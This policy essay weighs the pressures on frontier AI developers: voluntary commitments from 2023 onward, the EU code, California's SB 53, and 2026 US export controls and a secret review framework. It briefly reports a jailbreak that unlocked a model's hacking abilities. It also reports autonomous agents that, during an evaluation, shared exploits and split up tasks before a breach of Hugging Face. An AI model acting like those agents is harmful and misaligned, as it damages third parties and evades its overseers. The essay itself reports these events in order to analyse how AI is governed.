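Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that companies mostly reported what they were already doing. Every company described its model's capabilities, which helps to sell the model. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, although both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The item on sharing information with the government more likely reflects a real change, because OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit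 for it by agreeing in 2024 to let a government institute test their models. They agreed only after the government had created the institute.

### Safety policies after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made a narrower promise. Each agreed to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would measure those risks and what level it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

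Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind before the summit, so the Seoul commitments did not cause theirs. The stronger evidence that the commitments had an effect comes from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their first policies around the deadline. xAI published a draft that month and finished it in August. Several other signatories missed the deadline altogether.

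Setting a deadline for a specific document seems to have had more effect than the vaguer promises of 2023. But each company chose its own limits and could change them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy so that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The response to the deadline is therefore good evidence that the commitments led companies to write policies, but it does little to show that any company held back a model it would otherwise have released.

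### The European code of practice

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice backed by a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2025 the act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. The code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

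OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act. The European Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories followed the code, and would be lenient in the first year with those that had not yet fully implemented it. A company that refuses has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. The act applies whether or not a company signs, and signing does not guarantee compliance. The Commission is due to gain the power in August 2026 to impose fines under the act of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

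The high rate of signing is therefore weak evidence for voluntary codes in general. As with the FDA's cybersecurity guidance after 2022, companies would have had to do much of the work anyway, and the code described what the regulator expected.

### SB 53 and the frameworks companies write

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write and follow their own safety standards, rather than standards set by the state.

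The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, which include incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It must explain how it takes account of national and international standards, which gives documents such as NIST's AI framework an indirect role. If the company significantly changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, send regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and protect employees who report dangers.

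Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore lets the state attorney general enforce policies like the ones companies promised in Seoul, though a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

The first public dispute under the law was about the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act independently over long periods. A company that expects a prosecutor to read its framework has a reason to write it more carefully, but in making the wording clearer it can also narrow what it promises.

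The penalty for one violation would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties, and far less for the largest ones. These companies probably worry more about an investigation, or about an employee giving evidence.

### Voluntary access and a compulsory withdrawal

The US government's approach changed quickly in 2026. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

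The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the 30 days come before this limited release, not just before the public one. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

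Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. The order was based on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

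The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

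The controls ended on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

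The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the licence requirement in exchange for security commitments. In its letter, the Commerce Department kept the right to reinstate the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet those commitments, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic could therefore face a penalty for breaking them, much like a company under an FTC consent order, although other developers have made similar-sounding promises without a comparable penalty.

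Without being ordered to, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that officials had asked it to do this. It did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but saw it as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

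OpenAI plausibly agreed because it feared being treated like Anthropic, since the request came only two weeks after the export controls. But developers were already limiting early access to their strongest hacking models, as Anthropic had with Mythos, so OpenAI might have accepted a short delay even without the threat. The best evidence that the government influenced OpenAI is the company's own objection, which suggests that it would have preferred a wider launch.

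### A framework the public can't read

On 4 August the leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework the order had called for. The administration decided not to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reconstructed its contents from accounts by people familiar with the process and from other reports.

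The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they match the best available models and pose a national security risk. According to one source, officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for a review of up to 30 days by officials from several agencies. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it.

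Keeping the framework secret removes one of the main benefits of guidance, which is that firms can learn in advance what the government expects. A smaller developer that was not part of the discussions can't prepare for a test it has never seen. Nolan reports that some small and open-source developers also feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer has followed the framework.

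### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and distrusts the president's motives, but critics of regulation reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto pre-approval regime, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, used similar language.

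One question in June was whether the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the action was an attempt to hurt the company and called it an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed the policy went beyond one company.

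The main counterargument is legal. Just Security points out that the order creates no permit requirement, and that the administration could not have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Courts would quickly block any attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats the review as voluntary, and warns that it could miss important models if major developers decline to take part.

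Both descriptions can be accurate. The order gives nobody the power to stop a release, but ten days later the Commerce Department stopped one using export controls, a separate power. A developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" review has to consider both facts. Even so, the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence useful to its holder. A drug company knows what it has to submit and can challenge a refusal in court, while a developer that completes the AI review has no public assurance that the government will not restrict its model afterwards.

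Most of the evidence for de facto licensing comes from two releases within a few weeks of each other. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't count how many later models went through it or how many developers refused.

### More promises, and bills that could replace them

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another document at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The president published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to independent audits, board oversight and internal controls that monitor their models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*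 adds that the document leaves room for later federal legislation.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more favourable, calling the commitment a positive step in many ways, though one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The promise of independent audits is easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, because anyone can ask a company who its auditor is and what the audit covered. Two months is too short to judge the results.

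Two more documents followed in Europe. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call had no means of enforcement. In early December several developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had invited them to a meeting. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that works on relations with the United States, drafted the principles.

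OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed all six of these documents, from the 2023 commitments to the Dumfries House Principles. Companies that sign so readily probably expect signing to require little of them, so another signature is weak evidence that they will behave differently.

Congress could replace some of these promises with law. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers and override some state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency instead of the national security agencies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, whereas Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before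 a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these proposals had become law by 4 December.

### How strong each pressure is

The largest American developers face pre-approval in practice, although no statute requires it. GPT-5.6's broad launch came after a 12-day wait. A developer's incentive to wait depends on how much cooperation reduces the risk of a forced withdrawal. Suppose a 12-day delay costs a developer $120 million, a forced withdrawal would cost $500 million, and the chance of one is 40 percent if the developer refuses to wait. Waiting is worthwhile if it cuts that chance to 10 percent, which saves an expected $150 million, but not if it cuts the chance only to 20 percent, which saves an expected $100 million.

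Anthropic's experience suggests that the reduction may be modest. The company had worked with the government for weeks before the launch, including on tests of Fable's safeguards, but still lost its model three days after release. But it recovered the model within three weeks, and its existing contacts may have helped.

Developers also have repeated contact with officials. Anthropic describes nearly two years of joint work on testing, and by May 2026 at least five large developers had agreements with the Commerce Department. But unlike bank examiners, the department's testing centre does not rate companies or give them time to resolve formal criticisms. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and had to act at once.

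The influence of internal safety staff is harder to judge. Anthropic doubled the number of employees working on its safeguards in the month before Fable's launch by moving people from other teams, so safety staff can get substantial resources. But only Google and Inflection, not OpenAI, met Wang and colleagues' standard for empowering their trust and safety teams. Unlike the compliance officers in Parrillo's study, AI safety researchers often wrote their company's policy before governments asked other companies to copy the idea. Some companies therefore face pressure from their safety staff, but that pressure may owe little to government guidance.

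Enforcement exists and is severe, but the harshest sanction has little connection to the voluntary documents. The government did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment when it imposed export controls. If a company can be sanctioned even when it cooperates, others have less reason to cooperate, though the threat does give them a reason to strengthen their safeguards. Europe's fines are large and more clearly tied to specific duties. SB 53's penalties are the most directly tied to what a company itself has said, but they are the smallest. The FTC could also treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it misled consumers, as it has in privacy cases.

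Lawsuits put pressure on developers over harm to identifiable people. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and a week later the company announced parental controls. The publicity may have mattered as much as the lawsuit. The pressure is weak over catastrophic risks, because nobody can sue for a disaster that has not happened and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. After an accident, a court might use a developer's own safety policy as evidence of what a careful company would have done, which would give the policy more weight than the developer intended.

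Buyers put little pressure on developers to follow safety commitments. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic towards fewer restrictions, and there is no public evidence that many business customers make their purchases conditional on the White House or Seoul commitments. Business partners can also help by finding safety problems. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found the problem that led to the export controls. A partner with its own security team may be more likely than a government inspector to detect a weakness.

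Insurers have very little influence so far. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims. A company that insures itself has no outside insurer asking about its safeguards, although it keeps more of the risk.

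Investors could demand that developers follow these documents, but there is no evidence that they do. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control most of the votes at its parent company, so other shareholders can't force a change at either. Investors in a fast-moving market may also lose more from a delayed release than from a broken promise. The June episode could change how they weigh those risks, because it showed that a government can take a company's best product off the market overnight.

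### Where the comparison with banks and device makers fails

Frontier developers often know more about their models than the officials who test them, whereas an FDA reviewer may have seen dozens of similar devices. The government also depends on the developers' help. Anthropic has promised evaluators staff, computing power and expertise, and it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If officials adopt that scale, these companies will comply with it from the first day, but their compliance would not show that the government had influenced them.

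The dispute over Fable shows why expertise matters. The government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same finding. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the change. If that is right, the government's specialists were less worried than the officials who imposed the controls.

A medical device can harm few patients before it goes on sale, but an AI model can cause harm before release because its developer can use it internally for months. According to Nolan, OpenAI's security researchers described how, during the evaluation of an unreleased model, autonomous agents shared partial exploits and divided up tasks before a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review that starts 30 days before release would come too late to catch such activity. SB 53 at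 least requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

The largest gap concerns foreign models. A foreign bank needs American regulators' permission to open a branch in the United States, but a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights online for anyone to download. Nolan's sources indicated that the August framework leaves out such open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. These developers need no approval from Washington and have no regular contact with its officials. When Anthropic tested the finding that had led to Fable's withdrawal, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws, so attackers could still find at least those flaws without Fable.
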